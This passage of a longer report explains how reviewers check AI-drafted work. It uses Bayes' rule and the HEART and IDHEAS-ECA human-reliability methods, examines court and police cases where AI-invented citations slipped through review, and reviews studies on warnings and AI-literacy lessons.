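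All of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show how years of working with AI affect someone's ability to check it. One study of routine use suggests that even established skills can fade. Sánchez describes its comparison of colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began regularly using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Other things may have changed over the same period, and Sánchez cautions that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effect is. But if the effect is real, reviewers may be worse at checking work today than their years of experience suggest.

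## How should the situation change the judgement of an output that looks sound?

A team lead who finds nothing wrong in an AI-drafted briefing has some evidence that it is sound, but how confident the lead should be depends on the situation. A deadline can make the lead less likely to catch errors, and an unfamiliar subject or a junior analyst can mean there are more errors to catch. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine these facts with the outcome of the review.

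### What it means to pass review

Experts in the video-scoring experiment caught 44% of the wrong AI scores and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. Suppose the lead is as good at spotting errors, and 5% of the team's briefings are wrong. Out of 1,000 briefings, the lead catches 22 of the 50 wrong ones and passes the other 28. The lead also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound briefings and passes the other 855. So 28 of the 883 briefings that pass, or about 3%, are wrong.

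The team then moves into a field that the AI model handles badly, where 20% of the model's briefings are wrong. The lead reviews them with the same skill, catching 88 of the 200 wrong ones and passing the other 112, along with 720 of the 800 sound ones. Now about 13% of the briefings that pass (112 of 832) are wrong. If haste also cuts the lead's catch rate to 25%, 150 wrong briefings pass, and the share rises to about 17% (150 of 870).

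With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of passed outputs that are wrong = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

The top of the fraction is the wrong outputs that pass, and the bottom is all the outputs that pass.

The 5% and 20% base rates and the 25% catch rate are only illustrations. The 44% and 10% are measurements, but a lead reading briefings could do better or worse.

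In these examples, the situation matters more than the review. Passing review lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 3% in the easy field and from 20% to 13% in the hard one. An unreviewed briefing from the easy field is therefore less likely to contain an error than one from the hard field that has passed review. To reach 3% in the hard field, the lead would have to catch about 88% of the errors without raising more false alarms.

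The effect of a review is easier to see in odds. A 20% chance of being wrong means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a briefing passes, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*). This ratio is 0.56/0.90, or about 0.62, for the careful lead and 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83, for the hurried lead. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less a pass lowers the odds that the briefing is wrong. If a lead flags wrong and sound briefings equally often, the ratio is 1 and their approval is no evidence that a briefing is sound.

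The hurried lead might also raise fewer false alarms. If haste made the lead more reluctant to flag anything, but no worse at telling wrong briefings from sound ones, a catch rate of 25% would go with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. About 16% of passed briefings would then be wrong, which is hardly different.

### HEART: putting numbers on the conditions

To use Bayes' rule, the lead needs to know how much a deadline or an unfamiliar field changes these rates. Safety engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake. One method they use is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), the source of the multipliers of 11 and 17 in earlier sections. According to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), Williams first outlined HEART in 1985 while working for the Central Electricity Generating Board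 in England and Wales. Analysts have since used it in nuclear power, aviation, rail and medicine.

The analyst first chooses one of nine task types, each with a basic probability of failure under good conditions. The analyst then picks the error-producing conditions that apply, from a list of 38. Each has a maximum effect, the most by which it should multiply the basic probability. Because a condition is rarely present at full strength, the analyst also judges what proportion of it applies, from 0 to 1. The effect of each condition is:

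effect = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

A proportion of 0 gives an effect of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged, and a proportion of 1 gives the maximum effect. The analyst multiplies the basic probability by all the effects to estimate the chance of failure, and records any result above 1 as 1.

*Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) lists all the conditions in their original wording. Unfamiliarity, with a maximum of 17, means a situation that is potentially important but new or rare. The time condition, with a maximum of 11, is a shortage of time "for error detection and correction", wording that fits a reviewer's work well. Inexperience, for example that of a newly qualified tradesman, has a maximum of 3.

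For the briefing, suppose the team has a fixed routine for preparing and checking its work, and that failure means sending out a briefing with a mistake in it. The nearest task type is probably the one in which a person changes the state of a system "following procedures, with some checking". Its basic probability is 0.003, or three failures in 1,000. The lead has two hours, the field is new to the team, and the analyst is junior, so an assessor might choose these proportions:

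| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.3 | (11 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 | 4 |
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 0.2 | (17 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 | 4.2 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.5 | (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 | 2 |

The job's estimated failure rate rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 (0.003 × 4 × 4.2 × 2 ≈ 0.10).

The calculation also shows which changes would help most, and Williams designed the method partly for that purpose. Removing the time shortage would divide the estimate by 4, to about 2.5%. Giving the work to a team that knows the field would help about as much. Replacing the junior analyst with an experienced one would only halve the estimate. These comparisons don't depend on the basic probability of 0.003, so they can be useful even if that figure is badly wrong.

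### The evidence behind the multipliers

Three decades after Williams proposed HEART, Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against newer research. They reviewed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources, and included studies that had at least ten participants in each condition, used participants who resembled the working population, and reported usable data on errors. Only 180 papers qualified. For each error-producing condition, they examined how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using their own judgement to deal with outliers.

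They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including the three in the briefing example. But they kept a multiplier whenever they found no new evidence against it, even if they had found none for it, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper doesn't list the studies behind the multipliers of 17, 11 and 3.

Some of the six revisions rested on very little evidence. Bell and Williams raised the effect of each unnecessary extra team member from 1.03 to 1.2 after finding one relevant new study, in which people were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when someone else was present. They also added two conditions, time of day (up to 2.4) and distraction (up to 4). A lead who reads a briefing between phone calls might want to take distraction into account.

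Bell and Williams think it is settled that the effects exist and which ones are larger, but not how large they are. They are not neutral, since Williams created the method and Williams's company helped pay for the review.

The multipliers are also hard to disprove because each is a maximum. The increase by a factor of about 1.4 in the alien-prescribing experiment doesn't contradict a maximum of 11, because a proportion of 0.04 gives 1.4. But if 1.4 is the right effect for the lead's deadline, the estimate for the briefing falls from 10% to 3.5%.

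The best support for HEART as a whole comes from a 1997 test by Kirwan and colleagues, which Bell and Holroyd describe. Thirty practitioners estimated the chances of failure for 30 tasks, and the researchers knew the true values. Ten practitioners used HEART, and the others used one of two rival methods. With all three methods, higher estimates tended to go with higher true values, and no method clearly outperformed the others. Kirwan and colleagues also found room for people to apply all three more consistently.

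A correlation of this kind is good evidence that a method can rank tasks, but weaker evidence that its estimates are accurate, because estimates that were all ten times too high would correlate with the true values just as well.

### Why the estimate could be far off

Multiplying assumes that each condition has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. This is unlikely for the briefing, because a deadline that is comfortable for an expert may be tight for a junior analyst, who works more slowly. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, interviewed eight developers and researchers of such methods, and all but one thought that the conditions affect one another. The interviewees had no strong mathematical reason for multiplying. It was mostly a convention, and some liked that it gives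 cautious, high estimates.

The experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed mostly suggest adding the effects instead of multiplying them. The person they interviewed about HEART defended treating the conditions as independent by saying there was no evidence that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, but multiplying makes it larger. In the briefing example, the conditions add 3, 3.2 and 1 to a starting value of 1, which gives 8.2, while multiplying gives 33.6. Adding would lower the estimate to about 2.5%, a quarter of the original figure. However, a developer of a nuclear version of HEART had seen data in which some combined effects were larger than the sum.

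The proportions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a precise number. The method gives the lead no way to determine whether the time shortage is 0.3 or 0.5. A more worried assessor who chose 0.5 for time, 0.4 for unfamiliarity and 0.7 for inexperience would get an estimate of 32%, while a more relaxed one who chose 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 would get 2.5%. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different results for the same task.

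Aghaei and colleagues try to reduce this problem by asking experts how sure they are of each proportion and giving more weight to the more confident answers. This uses more of what the experts think, but a confident expert can be wrong, and the method still has no measurements to correct such errors.

The choice of task type matters even more. An analyst could reasonably classify judging a briefing as a "complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill", which has a basic probability of 0.16. With the same three conditions, the result is 5.4, which the analyst would have to record as certain failure. Some task types also include a condition in their description. One with a basic probability of 0.09 covers fairly simple work done quickly or with little attention, so adding a time shortage could count the same haste twice.

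Williams drew the original conditions from experiments on response time, learning and memory, and none of these numbers comes from people reviewing AI output. No condition on the list quite describes a fluent, well-formatted error. The closest may be a "low signal-noise ratio", which has a maximum multiplier of 10. An assessor who included it at half strength would multiply the estimate by another 5.5.

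The basic probabilities fit AI review poorly too. If we treated the review alone as a procedural task, the 0.003 would mean that a reviewer under good conditions misses three errors in 1,000, but the video experts missed 56% of the planted errors. HEART also has no separate place for the AI model's error rate, so a lead can't use its 10% in Bayes' rule as either the base rate or the miss rate.

### The US nuclear regulator's method

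The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has begun using a newer method called IDHEAS-ECA. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report, describe the method's structure and the data behind it. It has 20 factors. Three of them (how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and how complete and reliable the information is) set the basic probability of error. The other 17, including time pressure and training, adjust it. Each has a weight, and the analyst adds up the increases instead of multiplying them:

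adjustment = 1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …

This is the same kind of addition that turned 33.6 into 8.2. It isn't a full IDHEAS-ECA estimate for the briefing, because a full estimate would include unfamiliarity in the basic probability.

The method also separates two effects of a deadline that HEART combines. People may make more mistakes because they feel rushed, or they may run out of time. If *P*c is the chance of a mistake when there is enough time, and *P*t is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available, the total chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t). Suppose the lead has a 2.5% chance of making a mistake with enough time, and a 30% chance of not finishing the necessary checks by five o'clock. The total is 1 − 0.975 × 0.70, or about 32%, and nearly all of it comes from running out of time. The lead would therefore reduce the chance of failure much more by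 checking fewer claims than by trying to stay calm.

Pressure also seems to affect some kinds of work more than others. In the studies Xing and colleagues collected, time pressure and stress made errors about 1.2 to 2 times as common when people had to detect something, such as a signal on a display, and 1.5 to 7 times as common when they had to understand a situation or make a decision. If this carries over to a briefing, a hurried lead might still notice that a total doesn't match its rows but be much worse at judging whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

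Like the hotel-review experiment, one of those studies suggests that time pressure can do harm even when people have enough time. In it, 120 students worked on geometric puzzles, and some were told that each puzzle would soon disappear from the screen. Only a fifth of the puzzles did, and only after the students had had enough time. Their error rate still rose from 1.2% to 4.6% on simple puzzles and from 8.3% to 37.5% on complex ones.

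IDHEAS-ECA has more visible data behind it than HEART, but it still isn't ready for office work. Xing and colleagues say that nobody has independently verified the individual figures, and they advise practitioners to check them before using them. The data collection ends in 2019, before language models were common in offices, and many of its studies involve plant operators, pilots or students doing puzzles. Adding the weights can also produce impossible results. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the method, the estimated probability of error exceeded 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of failure.

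### Deciding what to check more closely

The person interviewed about HEART told Baweja and colleagues that exact numbers matter less than finding the most influential conditions. Nuclear analysts already use rough estimates this way. Bell and Holroyd describe screening, in which analysts first give every task a deliberately pessimistic estimate. They drop the tasks that hardly affect the overall risk even with that estimate, and study the rest in detail.

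A lead with several AI-drafted documents to approve could do something similar. The table compares the briefing with three other drafts, using maximum effects from HEART and illustrative proportions. The last two columns show each draft's probability as a multiple of the basic probability if the lead multiplied the effects or added the increases.

| Draft | Time | Unfamiliarity | Inexperience | Multiplied | Added |
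|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report, experienced analyst, due next week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly report, junior analyst, due in an hour | 6 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Report on a new market, experienced analyst, due next week | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| The briefing | 4 | 4.2 | 2 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The routine report ranks as the least risky whether the lead multiplies or adds the effects, but the order of the other three drafts changes. The briefing is clearly the riskiest if the lead multiplies, while the report on a new market comes slightly ahead of it if the lead adds. HEART can therefore help a lead separate routine work from risky work, but it isn't reliable enough to rank several risky drafts.

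Even a rough division between easy and hard fields helps reviewers decide where to spend limited time. Suppose a thorough check, with every source open, finds 90% of the wrong briefings that passed the first review. In the earlier examples, checking 100 passed briefings would find about three wrong ones in the easy field and about 12 in the hard field. If each check takes equally long, an hour spent on the hard field would find about four times as many wrong briefings.

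The lead should also consider how much harm an error would do. A 3% chance of a wrong figure in a €2 million contract may deserve more attention than a 13% chance of one in an internal note.

A risky situation is a reason to check a draft, but it is rarely enough to reject one. Even in the worst of the earlier examples, about five sound briefings passed for every wrong one, so a lead who rejected them all would mostly discard good work.

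Neither HEART nor IDHEAS-ECA can produce a trustworthy error rate for AI-assisted work. A manager shouldn't tell a client, on the basis of a HEART estimate, that a briefing has a 10% chance of being wrong, or set a target such as "below 5%" and adjust the proportions until the estimate meets it.

To find its actual error rate, a team has to thoroughly check a random sample of drafts, whether or not they look suspicious. It could check 50 drafts of routine work and 50 on unfamiliar subjects. If it found three wrong drafts in the first group and ten in the second, its best estimates would be 6% and 20%. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be from 1% to 17% for the routine work and from 10% to 34% for the unfamiliar work. The team would also have to repeat the count after a major update to the AI model.

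## What warning signs were present in real failures?

Court orders and official inquiries sometimes show what a supervisor could have noticed at the time, because judges and inspectors can ask who wrote a document, who read it and why nobody stopped it. Checking a sample of drafts only shows how often a team's work is wrong. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have public records detailed enough to compare.

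### A trainee barrister and a client who did the research

The High Court in London examined two failures together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). In the first, a man was suing Haringey council for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision about his case. His solicitor and a paralegal, both at the charity Haringey Law Centre, hired a pupil barrister (a barrister still in training), who wrote and signed the legal grounds. The grounds cited five court decisions that do not exist.

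Some warning signs were in the text itself. The pupil wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, when the Act says it "may". One invented decision had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The court also noted the formulaic prose and the American-looking spelling "emphasized", although the pupil used the British spelling in letters. The legal mistake was the most useful sign, since a housing lawyer could have caught it by reading one section of the Act. The spelling was a weak sign because some British publishers prefer it.

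There were also warning signs in the working conditions. The pupil couldn't recall attending court with a colleague for a claim of this kind, and described a very busy practice in which nobody checked written work. The law centre had few staff and many cases. Its solicitor said that they did not normally check barristers' citations, and that it hadn't occurred to them that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist.

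The council's solicitor looked for the cases and couldn't find them. He wrote to the law centre in February 2025 to say so, and again two weeks later to say that they did not exist. His letters were a much stronger warning than anything in the document. The law centre's staff asked the pupil for copies several times and never received any. In March the pupil drafted a reply to the council that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors". She mentioned that she was still learning and asked whether someone could review it. The law centre's solicitor approved it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". A judge later ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

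The second case is Al-Haroun, in which a solicitor relied on legal research by his client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and its affiliate. The client had used AI tools along with legal search engines and other online sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real ones did not support the argument. One invented decision bore the name of the judge handling the application. The solicitor admitted that he had verified nothing. The client's lack of legal training was the obvious warning sign, and the High Court called it "extraordinary" that the lawyer had relied on the client for research rather than the other way round.

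### A senior partner on familiar ground

The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) concerns much more experienced people, lawyers at Butler Snow who were defending a former state prisons commissioner. In May 2025, they filed two motions that together contained five false citations. One lawyer drafted the motions, and a partner who was deputy head of the practice group then added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. The drafter read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. The head of the group did not read the first motion. He scanned the second, concentrating on the facts and headings, and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

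The citations had the right form, with plausible names, courts and dates. Someone had to search for *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* to discover that the only case they could find by that name was about a traffic offence in 1939. The team was also not new to the field. According to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*, the partner wanted support for what he thought was a well-established legal position.

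The partner returned his changes to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. The citations he added were the part that nobody checked, and the head of the group told the court that it was "rare" for him to add citations when supervising.

The drafter explained that he did not normally check citations added by his supervisors. The head of the group said that whoever adds a citation is expected to verify it, and that he knew of no other lapse by this partner in more than ten years. That trust had some basis, since an outside firm later checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from the lawyers' cases and found no other invented ones. As in the visual search experiments, a long run of sound work prepares people poorly to catch a rare error.

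In June 2023, the law firm Butler Snow warned its lawyers that AI output can look perfectly researched and still be wrong. It required written permission to use AI and full checks of the output. A partner knew about these limits and ignored them. Opposing counsel, who represented a prisoner, found the false citations. The judge reprimanded the three lawyers involved and removed them from the case. According to 1819 News, she wrote that the head of the group had assumed that the draft was true or "that someone else would check".

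### An emergency motion

A second check does not always help. Opposing counsel noticed errors in an emergency motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, filed in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that AI tools had invented cases and misquoted real ones.

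Nine days after the filing, the co-head of the firm's restructuring group apologised to the judge in a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. He wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" and that its separate review of citations had missed the errors. The urgency is the clearest situational warning sign, but we can't tell from it how long the second reviewer had or whether that person opened any of the cases.

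### A police report and a match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police had to justify keeping supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham. The commander planning the operation wrote a report for the local safety advisory group, with approval from the force's most senior level. The report stated that the club's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

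*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, describes how the police prepared their evidence. On 16 October, the safety advisory group advised excluding the fans. After strong public criticism, its chair asked for written evidence, which the police had to produce for a meeting on 24 October. Some of the material did not go through the unit that normally validates intelligence, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias affected the force's case against the fans.

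That bias may be why the invented match did not stand out. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only the match to AI. Several of the others made the fans' earlier visit to Amsterdam look worse than it was. For example, the report said 5,000 Dutch police were deployed, but their commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. A reader who already believed the report's argument had little reason to check whether the match had taken place, though checking would have taken only a minute.

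The chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI and, according to PC Gamer, blamed a Google search. But someone else in the force told the inspectors that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In a letter quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, the chief constable then told MPs that he and an assistant chief constable had only just learned this.

The group had already given its advice on 16 October, after a briefing that did not include the match, so PC Gamer's description of the report as having led to the ban is too simple. Cooke's views are also preliminary, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), which investigates complaints against the police, wrote to Parliament in August 2026 about its own investigation.

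Consultancies have had similar failures. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a report by the firm as full of AI hallucinations. The report was about AI, so working on a topic does not guarantee that people will take its risks seriously. The comparison below omits the KPMG case because consultancies rarely have to explain to a judge who drafted a report and who checked it.

### How often the three signals appear

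| Case | Deadline | Unfamiliar field | Junior or untrained author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haringey Law Centre | Heavy workload | Probably | Yes |
| Al-Haroun | No sign | Yes, for the client | Yes, the client |
| Butler Snow | No clear sign | No | No |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Yes | Unlikely | Unknown |
| West Midlands Police | Yes | Partly | No |

Each of the three signals is clearly or probably present in two of the five cases, and the Butler Snow case has none of them. We can't tell from these numbers whether the signals raise the risk, because they include no sound work for comparison. If 40% of all such documents are urgent, we would expect two urgent cases out of five even if urgency had no effect on risk. The experiments on deadlines, unfamiliar tasks and inexperience are better evidence that the signals matter. The Butler Snow case does show that work can fail when all three are absent,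 so a supervisor can't treat their absence as proof that the work is sound.

Knowing about AI did not protect people. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed invented quotations attributed to real cases. When someone pointed this out, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases unchanged.

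In at least three of the five cases, the person who could have checked the citations relied on someone else's standing, which makes this pattern more common than any of the three signals. The law centre trusted a barrister, and the solicitor in Al-Haroun trusted his client. At Butler Snow, the drafter trusted a partner, and the head of the group trusted both of them. None of these people could have named anyone who had opened the cited cases.

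### When the supervisor doesn't know that AI was used

The drafter and the head of the group at Butler Snow both said they had not known that the citations came from ChatGPT. More than two months after the report, the chief constable was still denying that his force had used AI. Such ignorance should change what a supervisor concludes from a text, even though the text is the same.

Suppose a partner adds five citations to a draft. If the partner usually gets one citation in 1,000 wrong, the chance that at least one of the five is false is about 0.5%. If the citations come from an AI model that invents one in five (roughly the lowest rate in the experiments from 2023 to 2025 mentioned earlier), the chance is about 67%. The draft looks the same in both cases, but a quick skim is defensible in the first and reckless in the second. A supervisor who doesn't know about the AI will judge the risk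 by the partner's record, as the head of the group did.

A supervisor who thinks a colleague found the cases also loses the category-based scepticism described earlier. They have no particular reason to suspect that the cases don't exist, and they won't think to ask for the prompt or the original response.

Sometimes writers don't know they have used AI. The pupil barrister in the Haringey case denied using AI tools for research but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court received no evidence that the false cases came from those summaries. In November 2026, two High Court judges called a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that the Guardian understood the invented case came from an AI answer in a web search.

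Some people know they are using AI but misunderstand what it does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that a legal AI tool was connected to Westlaw, a database of court decisions, and checked its own citations. The tool did neither, and invented cases appeared across eight filings. If a supervisor had asked whether the citations had been checked, the lawyer could honestly have said yes.

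Silence about AI is therefore very weak evidence that nobody used it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Under the High Court's rule, lawyers who rely on other people's AI research have the same duty to check it as they would for a trainee's work, whether or not anyone told them AI was used.

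### Counting the failures

The French researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known count of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in a public database. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Most entries involve people without a lawyer. When the legal data company Vaquill analysed the database on 12 October, it contained 1,492 American cases, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Similarly, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

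Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025.

| Size of firm | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Pfefferkorn also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so small firms could account for many of these cases without being more careless. We can't compare error rates without knowing how many filings each type of firm makes and how many of those involve AI. Half of the firms had only one lawyer, so many of these cases probably involved no second reviewer and show what happens without supervision more than how supervision fails.

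The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem in court. Lee, a barrister, still considers them a significant problem.

The latest figures will probably rise, because some decisions are added to the database late. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the whole quarter so far, so some of the additions must have been older decisions. A fall in invented cases also wouldn't show that subtler errors, such as citing real cases that don't support the argument, are becoming rarer.

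### What the records leave out

All these cases became public because someone outside the organisation noticed the error. If a reviewer at a law firm catches an invented case before filing, no judge writes about it, so we can't tell from court records how often internal checks succeed. In one near miss that did surface, the Haringey pupil had also cited non-existent cases in a separate County Court matter, and the barrister who took over the hearing pointed them out.

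Court filings also get unusually close scrutiny because opponents have a strong incentive to look up each citation. Opponents found the errors in three of the four legal cases above. Nobody has that incentive with an ordinary office briefing, so the same mistake could go unnoticed for years.

Some entries may not involve AI at all. Charlotin includes decisions in which AI use was "merely alleged", and Lee warns that inclusion in the British collection does not establish that anyone used AI. Vaquill found that the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified" for about four fifths of the American entries involving lawyers. In the Haringey case, the High Court did not decide whether the pupil had deliberately invented the cases or had used AI and untruthfully denied it.

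People's explanations need the same caution, since their careers may depend on what they say. The pupil first told a judge that she kept photocopied cases in a box, then denied ever having done so. She blamed poor supervision, which her chambers disputed. Documents can correct such accounts. The paralegal seemed to have written the dismissive letter to the council until internal emails showed that the solicitor had told her to pass on the pupil's words.

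Hindsight is harder to correct for. Now that we know the West Ham match never happened, its exact date seems an obvious thing to check, but to a reader in October 2025 it was one specific claim among many. The 2:45 a.m. email at Butler Snow also looks suspicious in hindsight. Partners probably send sound revisions at that hour too, but courts have no reason to record them.

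## What helps people detect more errors?

Butler Snow warned its lawyers in writing about AI's mistakes nearly two years before one of its partners added invented cases to a motion. Warnings are the easiest measure an organisation can take, and when they work, they make people more inclined to doubt the work they review. Other measures teach reviewers where to look or make checking easier. The difference matters because greater doubt alone, as we saw, leads people to reject more correct work as well as more incorrect work.

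### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Randomly selected students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the notice more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a change.

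A warning reduced errors in two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants pretended to be doctors and classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. An invented AI system labelled 60 pictures, 50 correctly and ten incorrectly. The ten it got wrong all had the same mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified the pictures that the AI got wrong.

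| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
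| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that organisations should emphasise an AI system's error rate rather than its accuracy. The data don't quite support that, because the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The only clear difference was between people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and people who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the later pictures.

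The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group, and this time the warning had no significant effect while people were using the AI. Warned participants made about eight times as many errors as people who classified the same pictures alone. When everyone then worked without AI, people who had seen the warning misclassified 15% of this type of picture, compared with 24% for those who had not. Vicente and Matute see this as a benefit of the warning, but the difference wasn't significant either.

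Several differences between the studies could explain why the medical students did not respond to their notice. Their cases were designed to fit both diagnoses, so a student who felt more doubtful had nothing to check the advice against, whereas anyone looking at the tissue could compare the colours. The students were also already reluctant to follow ChatGPT. They gave its advice an average weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice, so a warning could not reduce their reliance much further. They also saw ChatGPT's standard notice, which they may have learned to ignore, while Vicente and Matute wrote a new message and put it on a separate screen. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. The third experiment shows that a new message about an easily checked answer can also fail.

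The warnings did not visibly increase false alarms. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the pictures the AI got right. But those pictures were very easy, and people have less reason to reject correct advice when they can see that it is correct.

Stronger appeals to scepticism have not done better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants in an image classification task to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, this did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment, in which drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods.

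Paying people for accuracy helps a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with an AI model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. Payment raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people without AI got right.

### Short lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found that a short lesson did not make students less likely to over-rely on ChatGPT's wrong answers. Nineteen Estonian students in their last year of school spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of confabulations. Another 17 students read only a brief introduction. Both groups then worked on eight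 maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was significant. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for the others. With so few students, the difference in sensitivity may not be real, but there is no sign of the improvement the lesson was meant to produce.

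The lesson would have done more harm with a better model. If ChatGPT had been wrong on one puzzle in ten and students had behaved the same way, those who had read the lesson would have wrongly accepted or rejected its answer roughly 15 percentage points more often than those who hadn't.

Students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT also usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they chose a different wrong answer in 47 of the 69 cases.

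Other lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru mention a five-minute text that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a short text that reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data. Unlike a general warning, the second text told people when to be doubtful. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a longer lesson with middle-school pupils. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 pupils attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail and what to do about it, and 40 did not. In a later science task, pupils from the workshop asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%) and judged the AI's answers more accurately, though the gains were modest.

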